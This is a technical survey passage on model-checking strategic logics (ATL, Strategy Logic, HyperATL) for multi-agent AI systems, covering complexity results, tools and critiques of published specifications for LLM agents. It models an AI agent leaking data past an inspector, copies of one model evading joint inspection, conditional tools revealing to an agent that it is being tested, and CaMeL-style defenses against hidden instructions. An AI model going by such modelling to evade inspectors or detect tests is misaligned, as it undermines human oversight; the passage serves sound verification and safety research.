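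An exact algorithm has to consider whole strategies. For memoryless ones, it can guess a uniform strategy, delete the coalition's other moves and use CTL to check that all the remaining runs reach the goal. In this example, H has only two strategies to try, and both fail. If H always presses left, a run through "right works" ends in "stuck", and if H always presses right, a run through "left works" ends there too. With 30 distinguishable situations and two moves in each, there would be 2³⁰ strategies, or about a billion.

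Complexity theorists classify such problems by how the resources they need grow with the size of the input. The classes that matter here are:

- P: problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- NP: problems where an algorithm can verify a guessed solution in polynomial time. Δ₂ᴾ allows a polynomial-time algorithm to call a subroutine that answers NP questions at once, and Σ₂ᴾ allows such calls while verifying a guess.
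- PSPACE: problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory.
- EXP and 2EXPTIME: problems solvable in exponential and doubly exponential time.
- NEXP: like NP, but with exponential time for the guessing and verifying. P^NEXP allows a polynomial-time algorithm to call a subroutine for NEXP questions.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class. In the table, "listed" means the input lists every state and transition, and "compact" means the input describes them using variables and rules.

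| Logic and players | Listed model | Compact model |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| ATL, perfect information | P-complete | EXP-complete |
| ATL\*, perfect information and recall | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-hard |
| ATL, uniform memoryless strategies | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| ATL\*, uniform memoryless strategies | PSPACE-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
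| ATL, uniform strategies with perfect recall | undecidable | undecidable |
| PATL, limited view and memory, probabilities known to within ε | in Σ₂ᴾ | – |

The PATL entry is an upper bound from Berthon and colleagues for coalitions that do not randomize. Checking ATL\* has the same complexity as LTL synthesis, which it includes as a special case.

### What makes ATL undecidable

ATL with imperfect information is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can check every case, only if players also have perfect recall and at least two teammates see different things. The table shows that checking remains decidable when players have a limited view and no memory, so the common claim that imperfect information alone makes ATL undecidable is too strong.

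*Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) contains the first published proof of the result in its title. Researchers had cited that result for years, relying on unpublished work by Yannakakis. The proof turns any Turing machine, a simple abstract computer with an unlimited tape, into a three-player game. The formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok is true in the game exactly when the machine runs forever, and no algorithm can decide that for every machine.

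In the game, player 3's choices select a position on the tape, and players 1 and 2 must play moves describing what happens there. Player 1 cannot tell the position from its neighbor on one side, and player 2 cannot tell it from its neighbor on the other. Since each must play the same way in situations that look alike to that player, the descriptions of neighboring positions have to agree. Players 1 and 2 can avoid errors forever only by reproducing the machine's entire computation.

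This trick works only if two players' views overlap without either containing the other. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, prove that the problem becomes decidable under hierarchical observation, where the players can be ordered so that each sees everything the next one sees. A coalition with one member meets this condition trivially, so whether a single human is able to press the right button is decidable even with perfect recall. An orchestrating agent that sees everything its helpers see could also meet it, but agents from two companies, each with private data, would not.

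### The price of composition

For a model whose states and transitions are listed explicitly, checking ATL is in the same complexity class as checking CTL and, in the worst case, easier than checking LTL. The advantage over LTL matters little in practice, because LTL checking time grows exponentially only with the length of the formula, and engineers write short formulas. A more practical difference is that an ATL checker needs every combination of the agents' moves, while a CTL checker needs only the possible next states. With twenty agents and two moves each, a single state has 1,048,576 combinations.

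Hardly anyone lists the states of a real system, though. Engineers describe components and let the tool combine them, and 30 components with two states each have over a billion combined states. A fair comparison therefore uses the right-hand column, where temporal logic is also harder to check. Checking it stays within PSPACE because a checker can explore the combined system one state at a time. To see whether a bad state is reachable, it only needs to store the current state (30 bits here) and the number of steps taken.

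For ATL, the same step raises the complexity of checking from P to EXP, and EXP-complete problems provably need more than polynomial time. He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, trace this result to van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge, who also showed that checking what a coalition can force in a single round is only PSPACE-complete, which by this measure is no harder than checking temporal logic. The additional complexity comes from games in which moves and responses go on for many rounds.

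He and colleagues study players with a limited view and show that, for compact models and uniform memoryless strategies, checking is P^NEXP-complete for both ATL and ATL\*. This corrects a 2015 paper by Huang, Chen and Su, which had classified both as NEXP-complete. He and colleagues found errors in both halves of the earlier proof. To show that the problem is at least that hard, Huang, Chen and Su used a formula about a single round, but checking that formula is only PSPACE-complete under the objective reading. To show that the problem is no harder, they assumed that guessing and verifying would suffice for a computation that switches many times between "for some" and "for all".

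Under the subjective reading, checking even a single round is P^NEXP-complete, because a coalition's moves must work in all the states its members consider possible, and there can be exponentially many. It also follows that the richer language ATL\* is no harder to check than ATL on compact models, at least by the coarse measure of complexity class. He and his colleagues suggest that tools which support only ATL might therefore be able to add ATL\* efficiently.

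### What the tools reach

Worst-case results say little about ordinary cases, so it helps to look at what tools have checked.

| Tool or method | Task | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCMAS-SL[1G] | sharing a resource among six processes | 257 states | 17 hours |
| ATL\*AS, infinite runs | the same | 257 states | 21 seconds |
| ATL\*AS, finite runs | reaching the end of a counter | over 3 million states | under 1.5 hours |
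| Exact search for uniform strategies | coercing voters | 225 states | 15 seconds |
| Upper and lower bounds | the same, with more voters | 50,625 states | 38 seconds |
| STV | an intruder among AI modules | about 94 million states | about 7 hours |

The first three rows come from *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025), which introduces the tool of that name. MCMAS is an established model checker for multi-agent systems, and the version in the table handles a fragment of Strategy Logic that includes ATL\*. The last row comes from the study in which Kurpiewski and colleagues used STV, a checker for strategic abilities, on AI modules that share what they learn.

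The number of states is a poor guide to how hard a requirement is to check. The resource-sharing task uses an ATL\* formula about infinite runs, for which a tool has to build large automata. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli found that checking finite runs is often several orders of magnitude faster. Finite runs also suit many AI tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines a language-model agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions. But if a system runs indefinitely, a requirement such as "the human can always stop it" still needs infinite runs or a time limit.

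The rows about voters come from the paper by Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski. The exact search took 15 seconds with two voters and timed out with three, at 3,375 states. The alternative is to compute two approximate answers, which takes less time. One assumes perfect information, so if it is "no", the true answer is "no". The other requires more of the players than they need to achieve, so if it is "yes", the true answer is "yes". In these experiments the two always agreed, which gave the true answer even with four voters. They cannot agree in every case, and the method failed on two older benchmarks in which players forget their own earlier moves. When the answers differ, a tool can report "unknown". In their work on multi-valued verification, Jamroga and colleagues show that adding truth values of this kind increases the computation only linearly.

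ATL\*AS assumes perfect information, including in its main application, a network of five servers with one attacker and two defenders. The tool checked versions of this network with more than a million states in under an hour. It also calculated the smallest budget that lets the defenders ensure a server is not compromised at the end, which was 10 to 14 units depending on the rule for when they may use each countermeasure. These rules depend on what the defenders have observed, which prevents some unrealistic reactions, but a strategy can still choose among the permitted moves based on where the attacker really is. Because the requirement concerns what the defenders are able to do, assuming perfect information can make the system look safer than it is, and real defenders may need more than the calculated budget.

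All these models are small compared with an AI agent. Twenty-two yes-or-no facts produce more than 4 million states, and the text a language model has processed contains far more information than 22 such facts. A checker can therefore only work with a simplified model, such as one of permissions, approvals and payments, in which the agent is a player that may make any permitted move.

### Strategies simple enough to follow

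A strategy may exist and still be too complicated for anyone to carry out. *Natural strategies* address this by counting only short plans. Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, define such a plan as an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and a move. The player uses the first rule whose condition is true, and the last rule always applies. If the lamp on the two-button machine stayed on, H's plan could be:

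1. If the lamp shows left, press left.
2. Otherwise, press right.

The size of a plan is the number of symbols in its conditions, which is 2 here if "otherwise" counts as one symbol. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≤k ψ means that A has plans of total size at most k that guarantee ψ. In the memoryless version the conditions describe the current state, and in the version with recall they can describe patterns in the history. The conditions must mention only what the player can see, so H cannot use a rule that begins "if the left button works", even though it is short.

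For a fixed k, checking memoryless plans takes polynomial time. If k is part of the input, the problem is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, the same as for uniform memoryless strategies. In practice, most of the time goes into finding a plan, because the number of candidates grows very quickly. Aruta and colleagues give a bound on that number, which is already about 3.6 billion for k = 3 with five labels, three logical connectives and three moves.

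A language model, Qwen3-32B, therefore proposes the plans, and VITAMIN, a model checker for strategic logics, tests them and accepts only those that work. On a new collection of 4,211 problems, the combination gave the right outcome 92% of the time, and it handled up to 50 states, coalitions of 11 agents and bounds up to k = 100. Every "yes" comes with a verified plan, but the system may also answer "no" when a plan exists and the language model didn't propose it. This makes the method well suited to showing that a human can stop a system, but it cannot show that a group of agents is unable to do harm.

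When the coalition is made up of people, the bound makes a requirement stricter and more realistic. ⟨⟨H⟩⟩≤5 F stopped rules out emergency procedures too complicated for anyone to follow under pressure. The bound applies only to the coalition in the brackets, so H's opponents can still use strategies of any complexity.

Bounding the size of agents' plans weakens a requirement that they be unable to do something. ¬⟨⟨P,Q⟩⟩≤5 F paid is weaker than ¬⟨⟨P,Q⟩⟩F paid because it ignores every plan of size 6 or more. Raising the bound k can add abilities but never removes any, since the shorter plans remain available. An inability that holds for k = 5 may therefore fail at a larger k as agents become more competent, even if nothing else in the system changes. It is also unclear what k should be for a language model, which can follow a list of a thousand rules that no human could. It is safer to set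 a small bound for the people who must be able to stop the system and no bound for the agents that must not be able to misuse it.

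## Requirements that ATL cannot state either

An ATL formula is about what one group of agents can guarantee whatever the others do. Some requirements on AI agents don't fit that pattern, because the agents may have interests of their own, they may be copies of a single model, their permissions may change while they work, or the company may tolerate small failures but not large ones. Logicians have extended ATL to address each of these cases, but nobody seems to have applied any of the extensions to a deployed AI system.

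### An inspector with its own interests

Suppose the inspector in the inspection game is also an AI agent, trained to catch as many leaks as possible. It can now check channel 1, check channel 2, or close both channels. A second design adds a fourth move, checking channel 1 and closing channel 2.

| Inspector | Agent uses channel 1 | Agent uses channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks channel 1 | caught | harm |
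| Checks channel 2 | harm | caught |
| Closes both | nothing | nothing |
| Checks channel 1, closes channel 2 (second design only) | caught | nothing |

The company would like safe behavior to be in both players' interest. A *Nash equilibrium* is a choice of one strategy for each player such that no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The inspector's goal is F caught and the agent's is F harm, and a player does better if it achieves a goal it would otherwise miss.

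The first design has no equilibrium in deterministic strategies. Closing both channels is safe, but the inspector would do better to open and watch whichever channel the agent tries. If the inspector checks the channel the agent uses, it catches the agent, who would do better to switch channels. If it checks the other channel, the agent gets through, and the inspector would do better to switch. The second design has an equilibrium in which the inspector plays the fourth move and the agent uses channel 1. The inspector catches the agent, who gains nothing by switching because channel 2 is closed.

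No ATL\* formula is true of one of these designs and false of the other, because every coalition can guarantee the same things in both. The fourth move leaves "caught" and "nothing" possible, while closing both channels leaves only "nothing", so closing both already guarantees anything the fourth move does. Each of the agent's moves leaves all three outcomes possible in both designs, and the two players together can bring about any of the three.

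### Strategy Logic

Strategy Logic can tell them apart because it gives strategies names. In the version by Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, a formula can contain ∃x ("for some strategy x"), ∀x ("for every strategy x") and (a,x), which assigns the strategy x to player a. With I for the inspector and L for the agent that may leak, the requirement that a safe equilibrium exists is

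∃x ∃y (I,x)(L,y)[G ¬harm ∧ ((∃z (I,z) F caught) → F caught) ∧ ((∃z (L,z) F harm) → F harm)].

1. ∃x ∃y picks two strategies, and (I,x)(L,y) assigns them to the players. This determines a single run.
2. G ¬harm requires that run to be safe.
3. (I,z) switches the inspector to another strategy z while the agent keeps y. If any such switch leads to a catch, the original run must already contain one.
4. The last part imposes the same condition on the agent, while the inspector keeps x.

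ATL cannot express the switch in step 3. The formula ⟨⟨I⟩⟩F caught would release the agent from y and require the inspector to catch the agent whatever the agent does. The equilibrium condition that Gutierrez and colleagues express in ATL\* avoids this problem because it does release the other players when a group deviates.

The formula requires only that one safe equilibrium exist, so there may also be harmful ones. To require that all equilibria be safe, we replace ∃x ∃y with ∀x ∀y and state that the equilibrium condition implies G ¬harm. An equilibrium can also be fragile. In the second design, the agent could switch to channel 2 without worsening its own result, and the inspector would no longer catch it. Mogavero and colleagues define a stability condition that forbids switches that leave a player's own result unchanged but make another player miss its goal.

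The time needed to check a Strategy Logic formula grows only polynomially with the size of the model, but no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds how fast it grows with the size of the formula. Checking gets harder with each additional switch between "for some strategy" and "for every strategy" in the formula. The formula for the existence of an equilibrium has only one switch, so it is far from the worst case.

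Mogavero and colleagues also identify a fragment that is easier to model-check, SL[1G], in which each block of strategy quantifiers leads to one temporal goal under one assignment of strategies. It is more expressive than ATL\* but has the same model-checking complexity. In this fragment, the choice of a move at a given history depends only on the other strategies' moves at that history, so the model checker can work move by move. An equilibrium compares goals under different assignments and therefore needs a larger fragment, SL[BG]. Mogavero and colleagues could establish only that its complexity lies between those of ATL\* and full Strategy Logic.

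If the company already knows the two strategies, it only needs CTL. It deletes all the inspector's moves except the fourth and finds that EF harm is false, so the agent has no reason to switch. The inspector has no reason to switch either, because it already makes its catch. Strategy Logic is useful when nobody has found the strategies yet, or when the requirement is about all equilibria.

These strategies are deterministic. *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)* (Gerlach, Löding and Ábrahám, 2025) introduces a logic that can express equilibria in terms of probabilities, but only for turn-based games. Model checking for this logic is undecidable in general but decidable if strategies have bounded memory.

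A proof that agents have no reason to break a rule also doesn't show that they will follow it. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two language models in a sealed-bid auction whose rules make it optimal to bid one's true valuation whatever the others bid, which is a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium. In 30 trials per model, one model bid its exact valuation every time. The other usually came close but was exactly truthful in only 3.3% of trials. In their negotiation experiments, Albayaydh and Zhao check each message against the protocol before delivering it, which is a requirement on runs. They consider this much lighter than model checking and better suited to live systems.

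### Copies of one model

Suppose the company returns to the original inspection game, where the inspector can only check a channel, and adds a second inspector. Together they can check both channels, so ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ¬harm is true. But if both inspectors run the same deterministic model on the same input, they always check the same channel, and the agent can use the other one.

Beutner and Finkbeiner (2023), in *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing*, introduce a logic called HyperATL\*ₛ that can require players to share a strategy. Its formulas also name the runs they are about. With {1=2} for the constraint that players 1 and 2 use the same strategy, the requirement on the inspectors becomes

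⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩{1=2} π. G ¬harm_π.

This means that the two inspectors have a shared strategy that prevents harm on every resulting run π. It is false because both inspectors see the same history, so a shared strategy gives them the same move.

Ordinary ATL therefore overstates the abilities of copies that receive the same input, just as it does for players with a limited view, and again the error is dangerous only for ability requirements. Adding the sharing constraint to an inability requirement could be a mistake. Suppose two agents can force a payment only if one submits it and the other approves it in the same round. Two copies that always move alike can never do this, but real copies rarely have identical inputs. If one copy's prompt contains the words "you are the approver", the same policy can produce different moves, so the model should allow the copies to move independently.

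Random choice can also make copies act differently. If each inspector tosses its own coin to choose a channel, both miss the agent's channel with probability 1/4, compared with 1/2 for a single inspector. Telling the inspectors which channel to check reduces the probability to zero.

We can build strategy sharing into the model by replacing the two inspectors with a single player whose chosen move both carry out. Ordinary ATL then gives the right answer. SL[1G] can also express sharing by assigning one strategy to two players, as in (1,x)(2,x). HyperATL\*ₛ adds more when a requirement compares several interactions. For example, a company may want its night shift N to be able to stop a system at least as fast as its full team T:

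⟨⟨N⟩⟩π. ⟦T⟧π′. (¬stopped_π′ U stopped_π).

This means that N has a strategy under which every resulting run π stops and, for every strategy of T, some resulting run π′ doesn't stop before π does. ATL can state a deadline for each team separately, but it has no formula for "at least as fast" that works whatever the deadlines are. Someone who knows the model can calculate each team's shortest guaranteed time and compare the two.

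Beutner and Finkbeiner use a similar comparison for a scheduler and two workers. If the scheduler grants a request, work starts after one round when both workers ask for it and after two rounds when only one does. All three together can therefore start work sooner than the scheduler and the first worker can guarantee on their own, and the logic can express this in a formula.

Another of their formulas applies when nobody can guarantee success. It requires a coalition to have a strategy that reaches the target whenever some run with the same inputs reaches it. For a stop control that depends on a network, the formula would allow failures that no strategy could have avoided.

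Checking a formula with one named run has the same complexity as checking ATL\*. Each further nested run adds two exponentials to the worst-case complexity. Beutner and Finkbeiner tested their tool, HyMASMC, on standard models such as card games and schedulers, using 20 random formulas of each kind per model. It checked almost all of them within seconds, and the slowest formula on the largest scheduler took about a minute. It could not handle a model of software development with roughly 15,000 states. Beutner and Finkbeiner note that not every formula they generated is a realistic requirement for its model, and they leave real-world scenarios to future work.

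### Permissions that change

An AI agent's permissions may change over time. Suppose an administrator is about to give the purchasing agent P a tool that overrides a stop. The company wants H to be able to stop a payment both before and after the change. In *The Dynamic Turn in Strategy Logics*, Galimullin and colleagues point out that existing strategy logics cannot express such requirements because they evaluate every formula on a fixed model. The paper proposes operators that let a formula change the model.

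Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026), in *I Would If I Could*, have worked this out for adding and removing moves. In their logic, ATL-D, the company's requirement is

⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped ∧ [pending: override → P]⁺ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped.

The expression in square brackets gives P the move "override" in every state where "pending" is true, and the rest of the formula is evaluated in the changed model. A minus sign in place of the plus would take the move away. The model must already specify the outcome of each combination of moves, including moves that nobody has yet.

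In their example, two robots carry an oxygen tank around a circle of three areas: a salon, a balcony that is too warm for the tank, and a patient's room. The tank moves only if both robots go the same way, and the second robot can only go left, so from the salon they can reach the patient only by crossing the balcony. Granting the second robot the move "right" lets them get there in one step. Taking "left" away from the first robot until they have reached the patient then keeps the tank off the balcony on the way.

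ATL-D is strictly more expressive than ATL, because the truth of an ATL formula does not depend on what an unavailable move would do. But the model-checking algorithm applies the permission change to the model and then runs the ATL algorithm on the result, so model checking is still P-complete. An engineer who knows which permission is about to change can do the same by hand. If the requirement is about runs, CTL is enough to check the changed model.

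Searching for a change is harder, because deciding whether an update of limited size can make a given formula true is NP-complete. The company could search this way for a small set of permissions that would let P and Q force a payment through.

Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann also study players with limited knowledge and find that conditional permissions can reveal information as a side effect. If an agent knows which moves it has and receives one of them only under some condition, it can tell whether that condition is true. For example, a tool available only during tests would reveal to an agent that it is in a test.

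If permissions change while the system is running, we can store the current permissions in the state. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026) takes this approach to a game in which a runner tries to reach a goal in a graph while an opponent removes one edge each round. It represents the changing graph as a game structure for ordinary ATL\*. This can make the model much larger, since 20 permissions that can each be on or off turn every state into as many as 1,048,576 states.

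Obstruction logics model defenders who block an attacker's moves. In *Coalition Obstruction Temporal Logic* (2025), each defender has actions that temporarily disable some of the transitions leaving the current state, and each action has a cost. The formula ⟨⟨D⟩⟩ⁿG ¬leaked means that the group of defenders D can prevent a leak forever with actions that cost at most n in each round. The limit applies only to each round, so a defense that satisfies the formula may still have a very high total cost over a year. Model checking is P-complete, as it is for ATL.

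*On Angels and Demons* (2026) explains that in the original obstruction logic, disabled transitions return after each step. The paper instead studies a "demon" that removes transitions permanently and an "angel" that adds them. The difference matters for an AI agent's tools, because suspending a credential for one request is different from revoking it.

An ordinary game structure can represent temporary blocking, although *Coalition Obstruction Temporal Logic* presents the fixed model as a serious limitation of ATL for cybersecurity. To model this, the defenders first choose what to block, the attacker then picks from what remains, and moves that exceed the budget are left out. Obstruction logic makes such a model shorter and easier to write, which may be reason enough to use it. The paper demonstrates the logic on a coalition of defenders facing coordinated cyberattacks, not on AI agents.

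### Tolerating small violations

An agent's guarantees often depend on assumptions about its surroundings. In the earlier example, P could keep paying forever despite H's objections once H had broken the agreement about when to object.

Murano, Neider and Zimmermann (2023), in *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, replace "true" and "false" by five grades. For the requirement G p, they are:

| Grade | What happens on the run |
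|---|---|
| 1111 | p always holds |
| 0111 | p fails at some points, but only finitely many |
| 0011 | p holds infinitely often and fails infinitely often |
| 0001 | p holds at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0000 | p never holds |

The grade of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is the highest grade that A can guarantee for ψ. An implication is fully true if its conclusion has at least as high a grade as its premise. Otherwise, it has the grade of its conclusion. A small violation of an assumption therefore excuses only a small violation of the guarantee.

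Let "kept" mean that H respects the agreement in the current round, and "safe" that P isn't paying during an objection. If H breaks the agreement only finitely many times, G kept has grade 0111. For ⟨⟨P⟩⟩(G kept → G safe) to be fully true, P must then eventually stop paying during objections and never do so again.

This formula belongs to the robust version of ATL\*, and checking it is no harder in the worst case than checking ATL\*. Robust ATL likewise has the same complexity as ATL. In fact, we can also write the requirement in ordinary ATL\* by listing the grades:

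⟨⟨P⟩⟩((G kept → G safe) ∧ (F G kept → F G safe) ∧ (G F kept → G F safe) ∧ (F kept → F safe)).

Everything after ⟨⟨P⟩⟩ is an LTL formula, so engineers can impose the same tolerance on runs and check it for an agent whose policy they know. Robust versions of LTL and CTL also came before robust ATL. Murano and colleagues motivate their logic with climate policy, autonomous vehicles and power grids but don't report a case study.

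The grades are too lenient for irreversible harm. A run with one forbidden payment and a run with a billion both get grade 0111, because the payments eventually stop in both. A company that can tolerate three bad payments but not four should add a counter to the model and require AG(count ≤ 3). This is an ordinary safety property, which a monitor can enforce if it detects bad payments in time.

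## What engineers write for AI agents today

Most published requirements for AI agents are rules on runs, written in ordinary temporal logic. If two systems with the same runs could differ on whether they meet the intended requirement, the formula has left something out.

### Thirty properties for agents that delegate

Allegrini and colleagues wrote 30 properties for systems in which agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to call tools and the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) to pass tasks to other agents. Sixteen properties (HP1 to HP16) concern the host agent, which takes a request from the user, splits it into sub-tasks and hands these out. The other fourteen (TL1 to TL14) concern the life of a sub-task, which moves through states such as "ready", "dispatching", "in progress", "completed" and "canceled". So far the properties are a proposal, and deriving models from real code to check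 against them is future work.

| Form | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AG(p → AF q) | 15 | Every request eventually gets a reply (HP1) |
| AG(p → q), with q about the present or past | 8 | A sub-task starts only after those it depends on are complete (HP10) |
| AG(p → AX q) | 5 | A canceled sub-task stays canceled (TL11) |
| EF p | 2 | It is "always possible" that the host replies (HP15) |

The first 28 state what must hold on all runs, and LTL could express every one of them.

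This does not weaken the eight properties in the second row. If a sub-task starts too early, the early start appears in the log and breaks the rule no matter who caused it. The five next-step properties limit which states a sub-task may enter next. For example, a failed sub-task with no fallback must next enter "retry scheduled", "error" or "canceled" (TL12). Neither the formula nor the English description specifies who chooses among these states.

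The 15 response properties are stronger than the corresponding statements about ability, because if every request gets a reply on all runs, it gets one whatever the other agents do. But the host may not be able to guarantee this.

### Waiting for someone else's agent

HP13 requires that every call to an outside agent eventually gets a response:

AG(call → AF response).

The outside agent may belong to another company and may never answer. HP13 is false in a model that allows for this, however well the host works, and if the model leaves silence out, HP13 is true only because the engineer assumed it. Allegrini and colleagues describe the property as both a guarantee and an assumption, but they also allow a call to end in a failure such as a timeout. If a timeout counts as a response, a host that gives up after 30 seconds satisfies HP13 on all runs, including those where the outside agent stays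 silent, so the host's company does not need ATL.

ATL is useful before anyone has programmed the timeout. Suppose a call is closed once it gets a reply or times out, but can also stay pending. In one system the host decides when to time out the call, while in another only the outside agent's server can close it. Both systems have the same runs, and the temporal property that every call eventually closes, AG(call → AF closed), is false in both. The ATL property that the host can always ensure a call eventually closes, AG(call → ⟨⟨host⟩⟩F closed), is true in the first system and false in the second. The first system is also the only one where a programmer can make the temporal property true by adding a deadline.

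TL4 has a similar problem, which a better temporal formula alone would fix. It requires every sub-task in the "dispatching" state to reach "in progress". If the receiving agent is permanently offline, the sub-task should end in "error", and TL9 makes that state permanent, so the run violates TL4. TL4 should accept "failed" and "canceled" as alternatives, as TL3 already does for a sub-task waiting for a fallback agent.

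### Nobody promises the user a cancel button

Allegrini and colleagues say that the user or an outside entity can cancel a sub-task at various points, but none of their 30 properties requires that the user be able to cancel one. Cancellation appears in five of the properties. Four include it as one of several permitted outcomes, and the fifth, TL11, makes it permanent.

Here two systems with the same runs clearly could differ on what the authors meant. In one, the user can cancel. In the other, only the outside agent can. The diagram of states and arrows is the same, so all 30 properties have the same truth values in both. The missing requirement is

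AG(active → ⟨⟨user⟩⟩F ended),

where "ended" covers every final state, because a sub-task may finish in the very round in which the user cancels it. For a known interface, the better version names the button:

AG(active → EX user:cancel) ∧ AG(user:cancel → AF ended).

The existing properties would also restrict such a button. TL2 requires a ready sub-task that needs an outside agent to reach "dispatching" on all runs, and TL4 then requires it to reach "in progress". Since a canceled sub-task stays canceled, canceling it in either state would violate one of these properties. TL14 adds that a scheduled retry must go straight to "dispatching" if the retry policy permits it. A user who notices a mistake just before the system hands a payment to an outside agent would therefore have to wait until that agent had started work before canceling. This is surely an oversight, and the repair to TL4 would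 fix it for that property, with similar changes needed for TL2 and TL14. Checking the 30 properties one at a time would not reveal the problem, because none of them is about what the user can do.

### "Always possible" and "if a plan exists"

The two EF properties are weaker than their wording. Allegrini and colleagues describe HP15 as guaranteeing that a reply to the user is "always possible", but EF reply, checked at the start, is true if a single run contains a reply, even if the host gets stuck forever on all the others. "Always possible" would be AG EF reply, and even that concerns only what all the agents can do together.

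This makes little difference, because HP1 already requires a reply on all runs after every request. HP15 therefore follows from HP1 as long as some run contains a request, and HP16, which is about building a plan, follows from HP2 and HP3 in the same way. The two properties add only a test that the model contains at least one working run, which is what Lamport recommends using possibility properties for.

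The most strategic sentence in the paper belongs to a definition. Allegrini and colleagues define completeness as the guarantee that the agents will find a solution or coordinated plan if one exists. Taken literally, this means

⟨⟨agents⟩⟩F solved → AF solved.

The formula HP12 requires only that every request lead to a plan or a clarifying question. The definition is stricter, because a system violates it whenever its agents could have solved a task by coordinating but didn't. Two systems can therefore have the same runs, including some where a task goes unsolved, and differ in whether they meet the definition. A system fails if its agents could have solved the task together, but not if only the user could have. This may be more than anyone would want to require of a system of language models, since every missed opportunity counts as a violation, whereas a good system can meet HP12.

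### Seven rules for a security analyst

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. It builds on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defense against hidden instructions. In CaMeL, one language model writes a plan as a short Python program, and a second model without tools reads untrusted text. CaMeL tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call as it happens. CaMeLoT turns the whole program into a finite-state machine and gives it to a model checker with rules in CTL. If the plan violates a rule, the first model gets the violating run and tries to repair the plan.

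Their main example is an agent that handles security alerts and may cut a computer off from the network, which they call isolating it. It has seven rules:

| Rule | Formula, slightly simplified |
|---|---|
| Confirm the computer before isolating it | A(¬isolate U confirmed) |
| Get human approval before a strong action | AG(strong action → approval requested) |
| Isolation must occur | AF isolate |
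| Resolve or escalate every ticket | AG(ticket → AF(resolve ∨ escalate)) |
| Do not isolate immediately after scanning attachments | AG(scan → AX ¬isolate) |
| Open a ticket before isolating, escalating or requesting approval | AG(any of these → ticket opened) |
| Do not block an address taken from untrusted text | AG(block → ¬tainted) |

All seven rules apply to all runs, and Nikolaou and colleagues say a linear temporal logic would have been enough for their examples. They wrote one unsafe plan for each rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL, which checks calls one at a time, caught only the last. This was expected, because they chose rules that a check of single calls cannot express. On 97 ordinary tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, 22 plans failed to do what the user wanted under both systems. The two systems agreed on 59 of the other 75.

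The approval rule falls short of its name, because it requires only that the agent ask. In the plan that serves as the safe example, the agent requests approval, isolates the computer next and never looks at the answer. Perhaps the approval tool halts the plan when the human refuses, but the rule doesn't require that. What the company presumably wants is for the responsible human R to be able to prevent isolation:

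⟨⟨R⟩⟩G ¬isolate.

This conflicts with the third rule. If R can prevent isolation, then there is a run without isolation, by the chain from AG ¬bad to EG ¬bad, and AF isolate is false. So no plan that gives R a real veto can pass all seven rules. The third rule has a good purpose, which is to catch attacks that talk the agent out of isolating an infected machine. Two different temporal rules would serve both purposes:

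AG(isolate → approved) and AG(approved → AF isolate).

CaMeLoT would need a more detailed model to check these. It ignores the conditions of "if" statements and treats each branch as something that may or may not happen, so a plan that isolates the computer when R approves produces the same arrows as a plan that does so when R refuses. The two payment designs have the same problem, but here it occurs in a working tool. The model omits whether R approved, which is what makes one plan acceptable and the other dangerous. Adding a label for "approved" would restore this information, and CTL would then be enough.

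### Rules taken from the user's request

Nikolaou and colleagues also derive rules from the user's request. A language model picks from ten templates and fills in the tool names, and ordinary code turns the result into CTL. The model identified exactly the right set of required actions for 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks. The templates avoid the unusable formulas that models can produce when they write CTL directly. Only 182 of the 655 formulas GPT-4.1 nano wrote this way were usable, but 493 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 494 were.

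One template is for "after a, b remains possible", which becomes AG(a → EF b). LTL can't express this, so the remark that linear logic would have been enough applies to the seven rules but not to all the templates. In the example, a user asks the agent to check recent transactions and change the password if anything looks suspicious. The resulting formula is

AG(check → EF change password).

A plan that changes the password only when nothing looks suspicious also satisfies the weak formula. The user's request is about how the agent responds to what it finds. Given a label for "suspicious", a rule on runs can express this as AG(suspicious → AF change password). The weak formula is a workaround for a model that doesn't record why the plan takes a branch. None of the templates has a place for the party that is supposed to be able to bring about b.

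### Thirty-eight studies and no ATL

Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 for work on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents, and included 38 studies. Temporal logic was the most common formal basis, used in 13 studies. Five of these translate English into formulas, four verify plans or systems, and four enforce rules. The count of 13 is generous, because three of the researchers later repeated part of the screening and agreed that three of the five translation studies were not about agents.

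Only two of the 38 studies verify multi-agent systems, and neither uses ATL. One combines several robots into a single automaton and checks LTL formulas about collisions and the order of tasks. The other, AgentVerify, represents a language model as a component of a single state machine that may do anything, and checks CTL formulas. Both approaches are reasonable for requirements that must hold on all runs. But neither represents the agents as separate players, so neither team could have checked what one agent can do without the others.

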